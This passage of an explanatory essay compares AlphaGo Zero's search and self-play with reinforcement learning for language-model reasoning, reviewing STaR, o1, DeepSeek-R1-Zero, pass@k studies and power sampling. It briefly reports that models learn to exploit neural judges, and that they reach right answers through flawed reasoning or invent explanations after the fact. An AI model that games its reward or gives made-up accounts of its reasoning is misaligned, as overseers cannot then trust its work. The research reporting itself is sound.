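| AlphaGo Zero | yes | 5,185 |

Surprisingly, AlphaGo Zero's network (third row) played almost as well as the program that beat Fan Hui, even though it chose each move in a single pass with no lookahead and the earlier program searched on 176 graphics processors. The network had learned much of what search found during training. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* that he had always found it mysterious how a network of about ten layers could replace such a deep search. Search during play still added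 another 2,130 points.

### Which moves deserve the credit

If a player wins a game with one brilliant move and five mistakes, the result alone doesn't show which moves were good. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In its self-play stage, the original AlphaGo rewarded every move in a won game, including the mistakes, and relied on more than a million games to average out the errors in credit. GRPO likewise rewards all the tokens in a correct solution, including those from mistaken steps, and relies on many solutions to average out the errors.

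Search gives much more detailed guidance than simple reward training. Dwarkesh Patel, introducing his Dwarkesh Podcast conversation with Jang, says that simple reward training must work out which of 100,000 or more tokens led to the right answer. AlphaGo's search usually picks much stronger moves, according to DeepMind's researchers, though Patel overstates this when he says it offers a strictly better action at every move. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts and got one grade for each. AlphaGo Zero played a similar number of games in its three-day run, but it trained on 1.4 billion positions (counting repeats), each with a target for every legal move.

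The search can provide these targets because it explores the positions that follow a move and uses them to update its estimate of the move's value. A language model trained with GRPO receives a signal that its solution worked, but no information about what would have happened if, say, it had taken a different third step.

### Where reasoning differs from Go

AlphaGo Zero's search used Go's exact rules to work out the position after any sequence of moves. Text is just as simple in one respect, because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. But ordinary language has no rules that forbid an invalid step in an argument the way Go's rules forbid an illegal move. Formal proof languages do have such rules, and DeepMind used them in AlphaProof, a system for olympiad mathematics. Exact rules may not be essential, however. Dean notes that MuZero, a later program in the same line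 as AlphaGo Zero, learned to plan without being told the rules.

A game of Go also has a definite winner. Human players end a game by agreeing on who controls which parts of the board. Programs can't do that, so AlphaGo Zero trained with a scoring rule that determines the winner mechanically from any final position. Developers of reasoning models make a similar choice when they train on problems with a single checkable answer. However, a win in Go counts no matter how strange the moves were, whereas a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. This matters in mathematics, where people often want the reasoning itself.

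In self-play, the opponent improves as fast as the learner. A program that plays its equal wins about half the time, so the results stay informative, and the next generation faces a harder opponent without anyone designing one. A mathematics problem doesn't get harder as the model improves, so developers have to keep finding new ones that the model solves only some of the time. Problems at the edge of human knowledge may have no known answer to check against.

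A Go program chooses among at most 362 moves, counting the pass, while a language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens, thousands of times in a row. There are $10^{50,000}$ possible texts of 10,000 tokens, compared with $10^{360}$ games of Go. These counts exaggerate the difficulty, since a trained model gives almost all tokens a negligible probability at each step, just as AlphaGo's policy did with most moves. Even so, running 1,600 search simulations before each token of a 10,000-token solution would take 16 million evaluations of a very large network.

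The biggest difference is where training starts. Even a Go game played with random moves ends with a winner, so AlphaGo Zero had something to learn from in its first game. A language model that produced random tokens would never write a correct proof, so it would have no success to learn from. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a pretrained model, so despite its name it is more like Master, which learned first from human games and then from its own, than like AlphaGo Zero.

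According to Dean, after board games DeepMind applied the method to video compression, computer chip layout, matrix multiplication and sorting routines. The method has spread well beyond Go, but in each of these problems, as in Go, a program can score an attempt automatically.

### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

DeepSeek's researchers tried to use search to train a language model in the same way, and described the failure in *DeepSeek-R1*. To make the search manageable, they had the model divide its answers into marked steps, so that the search could branch at each step instead of at each token. A value model, trained beforehand, guided the search. They then trained both models on the solutions the search found, and repeated the process.

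They give two reasons why the search didn't work at scale. First, the number of possible continuations grows far faster than in a board game. They limited how many the search could explore from each point, but the language model then tended to settle on mediocre solutions and miss better ones. Second, the value model steers every step of the search, so its errors affect everything the language model learns from. They found it very hard to train a value model that could judge partial solutions reliably.

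The second reason seems more fundamental. In Go, DeepMind could label a position with the result of a quick self-play game, and it did so 30 million times. To label a half-finished solution the same way, a developer has to let the model finish it, probably many times, using thousands of tokens each time. The label also depends on the model's ability, so a promising start looks worthless if the model can't yet complete it. Go has the same problem, but in self-play the opponent is equally weak.

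DeepSeek's researchers still thought search could improve a model's answers at the time of use, given a good value model. But they failed to reproduce AlphaGo Zero's cycle, in which search improves the network and the network improves the search. They cautioned that their failure doesn't prove the method can't work.

### Experience or search?

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI is getting close to the limit of what it can learn from human data. They expect further progress to come from systems that learn from rewards based on the real consequences of their actions. They argue that a system that learns from people's judgements of its actions can't discover a strategy those people fail to appreciate. Move 37 fits this argument well, since professionals asked to grade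 it on sight would probably have marked it down. Silver has since left DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea.

Thore Graepel, another of AlphaGo's main authors, argued in a 2026 essay for *MIT Technology Review* that move 37 came from deliberate search rather than intuition. He thinks language models have only intuition, because their chain of thought is just more next-token prediction, with no separate mechanism to weigh alternatives.

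Graepel has three specific complaints about language models, according to a detailed account by the Chinese outlet Sina Tech (新浪科技). The models keep no explicit, inspectable record of the hypotheses under consideration and the confidence assigned to each. They don't separate knowledge from reasoning. And they often make up an explanation after reaching an answer some other way. AlphaGo's search tree provided that kind of record, and Graepel wants a general version, with an independent judge that scores each reasoning step by how much uncertainty it removes.

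David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, replied that all three complaints apply to people, and asked whether he himself counted as able to reason. Graepel answered that people reason badly on their own, better with pen and paper, and really well only when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud said that giving language models similar tools should then be enough, and asked whether Graepel was planning to build this. The question was reasonable, since Graepel left DeepMind in the summer of 2026 and is raising money for a startup called Metis Reasoning, according to PYMNTS's *DeepMind Alumni Draw Investors Beyond Large Language Models*. Graepel and Silver both have a commercial interest in their side of the argument.

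Graepel is right, at least about the choice of move 37. But he gives little weight to the self-play behind the scores, without which the search would have been much worse at identifying which positions to aim for. His complaints are also mostly about whether people can trust and audit an answer. That matters a great deal in medicine, but less where a program can check the result, since a valid proof is valid however the model arrived at it.

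AlphaGo Zero's results also suggest that a network can retain some of what search discovers and use it without searching. Playing without search, its network was close to the level of the program that beat Fan Hui, although it needed search during training to get there. Language models trained only on final answers don't have search results to learn from. But while a Go network had to choose its move in one pass, a language model can write down an idea, test it, reject it and try another before it answers. If reward makes that habit more common, the model is doing some of its searching in the text itself.

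## Evidence from training runs without human reasoning examples

A language model, like AlphaGo Zero, can learn from its own attempts, with few or no human solutions to copy after pretraining. Researchers tried this on a small scale in 2022, and DeepSeek did it on a very large scale with R1-Zero.

### Retraining on a model's own successes

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, and put about ten worked examples in its prompt. The model then wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each question in a training set. The researchers kept the chains that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the fine-tuned model to write the next batch. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

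Each round trains the model to imitate its own reasoning, using only the attempts whose final answers match the answer key. Zelikman and colleagues show that this loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The model would have learned nothing from the questions it failed, so the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt and had the model write reasoning that led to it. They then removed the answer from the prompt and trained the model on the reasoning as if it had found it unaided.

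On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and no further training. Fine-tuning on the answers alone raised this to 60.0%, and STaR raised it to 72.5%. A model 30 times larger, trained on answers alone, scored about the same as GPT-J with STaR. On the GSM8K word problems, GPT-J scored 3.1% with worked examples, 5.8% with fine-tuning on answers alone, and 10.7% with STaR.

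These scores don't measure how the model's reasoning chains compare with human ones. The GPT-J baseline learned to answer without any reasoning, although GSM8K includes human solutions it could have trained on. Some of STaR's lead may come from letting the model work through a problem before answering.

In the one direct comparison, which was small, twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations of CommonsenseQA answers and were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to human-written ones. The researchers warned that this doesn't amount to human-level reasoning. They took it as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people, a problem that more careful or better-paid writers might solve.

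On GSM8K, the model's solutions usually had as many calculation steps as the human ones. When the number differed, the model's were mostly shorter, sometimes because it skipped steps and occasionally because it found a different route. In one case, it ignored redundant information and solved a seven-step problem in one step. So even in 2022, a model trained on its own successes could improve on a human solution, if only in a small way.

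The loop also depended on easy problems. In an experiment on adding long numbers without hints, the model generally became good at sums of one length only after it had mastered the length below. The model also had to be good enough at the start, and the loop failed with GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on arithmetic. Sampling more varied attempts to find extra successes made GPT-J worse, because it added more chains to the training data that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

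### What OpenAI's developers said about o1

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a set of lecture slides by Rush and Ritter, quotes a speaker in a video about o1's development. The speaker says OpenAI found that a model trained by reinforcement learning to produce and refine its own chains of thought "can do even better than having humans write chains of thought for it". The speaker describes the human-written approach, in which people write out their thought process and the model trains on that, as the obvious way to train a model to reason.

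This is the comparison at issue, and OpenAI had the means to run it. But the statement includes no figures, so we don't know how many human-written chains of thought OpenAI tried, how good they were or how large the difference was.

Giambattista Parascandolo, one of o1's researchers, gave a more practical reason in a talk that October, transcribed in OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). He said that records of careful thinking are hard to find because people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere, so OpenAI wanted the model to develop its own way of reasoning. This supports the premise that published solutions leave out most of the work, but the scarcity of good records is no reason to think that a model would learn badly from them.

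OpenAI also kept the training method secret. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, a late 2024 post in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert argued that OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, without tree search. But he suspected that OpenAI had other language models find where a failed chain of reasoning went wrong and write a better next step. If he was right, o1 learned partly from corrections it didn't write.

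### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

R1-Zero is much better evidence than o1 because DeepSeek published how it trained the model. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, and trained it with GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit exploration.

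DeepSeek prompted the model to reason first and then answer, and to mark where each part began and ended, but gave it no advice on how to reason. The reward for following this format had the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. Programs graded all the outputs. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as a judge because models tend to learn to exploit one.

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data for reasoning included about 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, along with programming tasks. The mathematics questions ranged from regional contests to international olympiads, but DeepSeek left out proofs because they are difficult to check. R1-Zero was therefore trained on problems with definite answers, and its results provide little evidence about fields where no program can recognise a good answer.

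At each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The penalty for drifting away from a reference model was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty measured drift from the original model only during the first 400. In this respect, the run was closer to the repeated retraining that lets a rare method overtake a common one than to the formula that always uses the original model as the reference.

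The choice of algorithm probably mattered less. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network to predict the reward from an unfinished solution. DeepSeek's researchers argue that this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier. In their tests of a smaller model on competition mathematics, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings but came close after careful tuning.

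### What improved

On AIME 2024, R1-Zero's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the final score to 86.7%. Human contestants averaged 37.8%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the single-attempt gain was from about 5 correct answers to about 23.

Results were similar on MATH, a wider test with a large collection of competition problems. Accuracy on the hardest of its five levels rose from about 0.55 to 0.90, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The easier levels had less room to improve.

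The model's solutions also grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens and included more checking and more switching between approaches, although training did not directly reward any of this. DeepSeek found that words suggesting reflection became five to seven times as common. Use of the word "wait" spiked after step 8,000, which DeepSeek describes as an "aha moment" in which the model's way of reasoning changed.

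A change in the training settings explains at least part of the timing of the spike in "wait". At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and its researchers say this caused a jump in both length and accuracy. With more room, a model can stop and start again, so the spike may owe as much to the new limit as to any sudden discovery.

DeepSeek's printed example of an aha moment is also less impressive than the name suggests, because it shows a model going back to check its work but not finding a new method. An intermediate version of the model is solving an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, then breaks off and outputs a statement that it has had an aha moment. It then squares both sides again, just as it did the first time.

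### What the model had already seen

R1-Zero was trained without human demonstrations after pretraining, but its pretraining text included traces of reasoning and answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers say they added no synthetic text on purpose. Even so, R1-Zero may have learned patterns from other companies' models that reinforcement learning then strengthened.

To test this, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released before o1 came out, so its training text can't have included o1's output. After reward training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions.

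This makes it unlikely that reward training works only on models trained on o1's output. It doesn't rule out help from earlier OpenAI models or, especially, from the large amounts of human reasoning in a mathematics model's training data. The comparison is also loose, because the instruction-tuned version is a finished product rather than a copy trained on human solutions to the questions DeepSeek used for reward training. On 30 problems, the difference is about four correct answers.

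DeepSeek's early failures suggest how much the starting model matters. Its first attempts at reward training used models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully. As their answers got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves. Qwen2-Math-7B is no bigger than the smaller one but specialises in mathematics, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek may also have improved its methods in the meantime. Still, the pattern matches the theory and GPT-2's failure in STaR.

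DeepSeek's conclusion is more cautious than its talk of surpassing human reasoning. Its researchers write that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power bring it out better than large-scale human annotation does. R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can improve this much without any human demonstrations after pretraining. But rising single-attempt scores don't show whether the model learned new ways to reason or began using the ones it already had more reliably.

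### Where examples still helped

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 for actual use, alternating between fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. Press accounts sometimes confuse the two models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) describes R1 as a product of pure reinforcement learning, which is true only of R1-Zero.

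Most of the reasoning in the first examples used to train R1 came from R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning, rather than from people. DeepSeek had R1-Zero make several attempts at each of a few thousand questions and kept the attempts that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results.

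*DeepSeek-R1* reports the scores below for the model at these stages. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench and Codeforces test competitive programming.

| Test | R1-Zero | Base model after first fine-tuning | After first reward training | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
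| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |

The base model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 59.0% after it was trained to imitate a few thousand rewritten reasoning chains, without any reinforcement learning of its own. R1-Zero needed millions of attempts to find this way of reasoning, but the base model could learn much of it quickly from written examples.

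The comparison between the first and third columns of scores is the closest DeepSeek came to testing whether examples limit exploration. Both models started from the same base and were trained by reward, but R1-Zero wasn't first trained to copy examples. DeepSeek's hypothesis predicts R1-Zero's higher scores in mathematics and science, but not its lower scores in programming.

Both results are hard to interpret. R1-Zero's mathematics scores jumped when DeepSeek doubled its limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt, but R1 kept the original limit in its first round of reward training. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which it found slightly lowered performance. These differences might account for some or all of R1-Zero's lead in mathematics. Because the examples were rewritten versions of R1-Zero's own solutions, the test is weak evidence about the effect of fully human ones.

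The final R1 was much better than R1-Zero at difficult coding problems. It solved 34.4% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 17.1% for R1-Zero, and its Codeforces rating was 585 points higher. Imitation doesn't explain all of this improvement, because the rating rose by 283 points in the last round of reward training alone. R1 also trained in more stages and on a wider range of material.

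Examples helped most clearly on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several programming languages. R1 scored 25.6% after reward training and 44.8% after a second round of fine-tuning that included software engineering data. DeepSeek had done little reward training on software engineering because checking each attempt took a long time. Examples can still teach a model skills it has had little chance to learn by trial and error because feedback is slow or unreliable.

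DeepSeek reports that R1 consistently performed worse when its prompt included worked examples. GPT-J, by contrast, had needed such examples to get started, and keeping them in the prompt during STaR's training improved its results. After training, R1 evidently did better with its own approach than with one suggested in the prompt. Another possible explanation is that R1 was not used to seeing examples, if its training questions rarely included them.

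### Copying what reward has found

DeepSeek also compared training by reward with training by imitation on a smaller model, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. One copy, trained by reward much as R1-Zero had been, scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. Another copy, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%, but most of those examples were chains of thought from DeepSeek's own reasoning models.

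Researchers call the second method distillation, because one model learns to imitate the outputs of another. Here, the smaller model copied reasoning that a far larger model had developed through reward, rather than human examples. The result suggests that a small model gains more from copying a strong reasoner than from developing its own reasoning through reward, but it is not evidence against training by reward in general.

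Both scores fit the theory. The distilled model came close to the 79.8% scored by its teacher, R1, but stayed below it. The copy trained by reward had no teacher to limit it, but it could learn only from its own successes, and a 32-billion-parameter model solves hard problems less often than one with 671 billion.

DeepSeek's comparison doesn't include a copy of the same model trained on human reasoning chains of similar length and quality, so we can't tell how much of the 72.6% depends on anything peculiar to machine-made reasoning. If 800,000 human records that kept all the checking and false starts worked equally well, the advantage of reinforcement learning would be that it produces such records cheaply, not that it finds a better way to think.

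## Evidence from repeated sampling: does the base model already hold the solutions?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gains on AIME 2024 were in single-attempt accuracy. Researchers can test whether such a model has learned to solve problems that its base model cannot by giving the base model hundreds of attempts at each problem.

### Estimating pass@k

Making exactly k attempts at each problem gives a noisy estimate of pass@k (the share solved at least once). Researchers therefore make a larger number, n, count the c right ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k attempts from the n would include a success:

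$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose k wrong attempts divided by the number of ways to choose any k attempts. If two of 16 attempts are right and k is 4, the fraction is 1,001/1,820, or about 55%, so pass@4 is about 45%. The score for a test is the average pass@k over its problems.

Suppose a test has ten problems and the base model has a 1% chance of solving each. After reward training, the model has a 90% chance of solving each of eight problems and never solves the other two.

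| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 72% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% |
| 64 | 47% | 80% |
| 160 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 92% | 80% |

Training has made eight problems much easier for the model but left it unable to solve two others, so the trained model looks far better with one attempt per problem, while the base model is ahead with 256.

### Crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they mainly used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each base model with a copy that another team had trained by GRPO without fine-tuning it first. They sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.6, allowed 16,384 tokens per attempt, and gave both models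 the same prompt, which contained no worked examples.

On all six mathematics tests, the trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Results were similar on tests of programming and of mathematics with images.

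The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. After training, the model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

Yue and colleagues also used perplexity to measure how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is low when a model gives each token a high probability. The trained model's solutions had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own solutions, so they are the kind of text the base model tends to write.

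This is weak evidence, because the test used only two AIME problems. Perplexity also averages over many tokens, so one very unlikely choice barely changes it. A single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, as unlikely as move 37 was under AlphaGo's imitation policy, raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by less than 1%.

To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read solutions to the problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its problems, and the trained model to 23. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had sound solutions to five out of six (leaving out one unclear case) and the trained model to four out of six.

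One of the two base-model solutions printed as correct reaches the right answer only because two arithmetic errors cancel out. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model gets a negative number, rejects it, tries again twice and reaches 73. In the last attempt, it uses 1,924 for a sum that comes to 2,024, and 805 for one that comes to 905. The example still shows a base model checking its work and starting again without any reward training.

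The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, including GRPO, PPO and DAPO, on 2,000 competition problems. On 821 similar problems, single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, while coverage at 256 attempts (pass@256) hardly changed, from 69.1% to between 67.0% and 69.7%. On MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, all six trained models were slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. Coverage fell with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450 of the GRPO run, single-attempt accuracy on the 821 problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%.

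Distillation did widen coverage. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs solved well over its base model's share of problems at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that a model can learn new reasoning from a stronger teacher, whereas current reward training only makes it use its existing reasoning more efficiently. However, the teacher was a much larger model that had learned partly from reward.

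Wu and colleagues compared fine-tuning with reward training on the same problem set, starting from the same model. On Minerva, the reward-trained copy led with one attempt, 41% to 36%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned copy reached 67%, the starting model 63% and the reward-trained copy 55%. Imitation can therefore preserve or widen coverage where reward training narrows it, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human-written solutions.

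### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its answer was correct and its reasoning was sound. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a copy that DAPO's developers had trained on 17,000 mathematics problems, and had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge each chain of thought several times.

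The base model again caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k. But when only answers backed by sound reasoning counted, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which appeared after the cutoff for the base model's training data, so the base model could not have memorised its answers. The gap was smaller on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no gain on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to the model's training problems, which all had whole-number answers.

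This is the best evidence that the crossing curves on hard mathematics partly reflect guessing, but it depends on a fairly small judge. Wen and colleagues agreed with the judge when they checked by hand cases where it had rejected the reasoning behind every right answer to a problem, but that check can't reveal flawed reasoning that the judge accepted. When they repeated the reward training, the model came to answer most of its practice problems correctly almost every time, but typically about 30% of those right answers still had flawed reasoning behind them.

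Programming should give cleaner evidence, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, but the results conflict. Yue and colleagues found that the base model overtook the trained model as the number of attempts increased. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B kept a clear lead over its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, at up to 1,024 attempts. Guessing can't explain this disagreement, so the training recipe or the difficulty of the problems probably matters too.

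### Longer and larger runs

Another objection is that the runs were too short. According to Wen and colleagues, NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) suggested that earlier experiments may have stayed within one subject and stopped before the model had explored much. The NVIDIA team trained a small distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer, periodically resetting the reference model as DeepSeek had. They reported new patterns of reasoning but also some loss of pass@k.

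Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on *ProRL*, later tested its models with up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. Across about 3,400 questions, the second version solved 48 that its starting model never solved and failed on 175 that its starting model solved. Some of these gains and losses are luck, since a model that rarely solves a problem can solve it in one batch of attempts and miss it in the next, but luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

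Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 points, the first version of the trained model kept its lead over the starting model up to the largest number of attempts tested. On a leg-counting puzzle, it led 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the starting model led 40% to 30% with 1,024.

Training for more steps doesn't necessarily help. According to *BroRL* (2025), the *ProRL* model had stopped improving after 3,000 steps, and another 134 hours of training with 16 attempts per problem made almost no difference. With 512 attempts per problem, the model improved again and in 98 hours surpassed the result of the 134-hour run. This fits the theory of rare methods, since a method that appears in 1% of attempts will almost always turn up in a group of 512 but usually not in a group of 16.

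*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during reward training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the average hid the gains. The base model would also have solved some of the problems it had failed if given another 256 attempts. In the ten-problem example, it has an 8% chance of failing a given problem 256 times in a row and a 92% chance of solving it in the next 256. So the newly solved problems are weaker evidence of discovery than they appear.

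*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reward training on a much larger model, with a trillion parameters and no prior supervised fine-tuning. The model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after this stage, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. A model with 104 billion parameters, trained the same way, scored 71.2%. *Ring-Zero* argues that what a model already knows limits how far it can explore, which fits the idea that the starting model sets a limit. But these are single-attempt scores, so they can't show whether either model solved problems beyond its base model's reach.

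The training a model receives before reward training may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying reward training directly to partly pretrained models raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The researchers suggest that sharpening occurs when a model has already been fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions. DeepSeek's researchers had suspected something similar about their first GRPO experiments. But Yue and colleagues found crossing curves in models without such fine-tuning, and the curves often crossed at more than 32 attempts.

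### What happens to the lost solutions

If a trained model no longer solves a problem in 256 attempts, it may have lost the ability to solve it, or it may only have stopped producing the right opening steps. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found evidence for the second explanation. The researchers had the trained model continue from openings that the base model had found but the trained model no longer used. It reached a valid solution 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% of the time on MATH-500.

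Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with its reward-trained copy on 120 AIME problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of tokens. This raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

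With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, significantly more than the trained model alone. Its lead over the base model was similar in size but less certain. The trained model had therefore learned useful choices that did not show up in its own pass@256, because its answers had also become less varied. In 16 attempts, it used about three different openings, while the base model used nearly 16. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered about a third of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy. The researchers caution that these results do not prove the trained model found reasoning the base model could not have produced.

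### One success in a thousand

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts may not have a usable ability. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, 1,000 attempts take ten million. That can be worthwhile when a program can identify the right answer, as in formal proof or well-tested code. Otherwise, someone has to find the one right answer among the 1,000.

A model's most common answer is often wrong even when another of its attempts is right. In tests by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the base model solved 37% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 16 attempts, but its most common answer was right on only 17%. For the trained model, the figures were 40% and 27%. The two models are almost level on pass@16, but the trained one is considerably more useful to someone without an answer key.

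The *ProRL* model's results on a hard graph-colouring task are more extreme. Training raised its single-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts, however, the model reached 100% both before and after training, so training added nothing by that measure.

By the same reasoning, AlphaGo's imitation policy would deserve credit for move 37, because sampling 10,000 moves from that position would probably produce it. But the policy alone could not distinguish it from the other moves. When people say that reinforcement learning finds a better strategy, part of what they mean is that it makes a rare good choice common.

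### Better answers without training

If reward training mostly makes existing solutions more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model might have the same effect. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested this without training the model or checking any answers. They raised the probability of each complete solution to a power α and rescaled the results so they summed to 1. At α = 4, the value that worked best, a solution twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

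Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each choice of token separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three solutions with a probability of 20% each. With α = 2, power sampling gives the first opening a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favours the first. Lowering the temperature to the equivalent value of 0.5 gives them weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so it favours the second, even though each of the second opening's solutions is half as likely as the first's.

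No one can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate the calculation. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then rewrites the text from a randomly chosen point. The sampler keeps one of the two versions, favoring the more probable text. The rewriting and choosing repeat ten times before the model writes the next block. On MATH-500, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

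| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single answer | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reward training on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Power sampling came close to reward training in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the reward training had not covered. Its answers were also more varied, and its pass@k on MATH-500 was higher than the reward-trained model's for every k above 1. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

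These results show that a base model can do much more than ordinary sampling reveals. Lowering the temperature alone accounts for two-thirds of the improvement from reward training on MATH-500, so much of that improvement isn't evidence of new reasoning.

Power sampling also differs from reward training in that it makes probable solutions more probable whether or not they are right, while reward training makes right solutions more probable. The two have similar effects when the model's most probable solutions tend to be right, which is less likely on hard problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that power sampling gave no consistent improvement on AIME. On MATH-500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reward training across three models, with both gains measured against sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Reward training can still be sharpening in such cases, but it has to raise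 the probability of right solutions that are unlikely under the base model.

### Limits of the base model and limits of human examples

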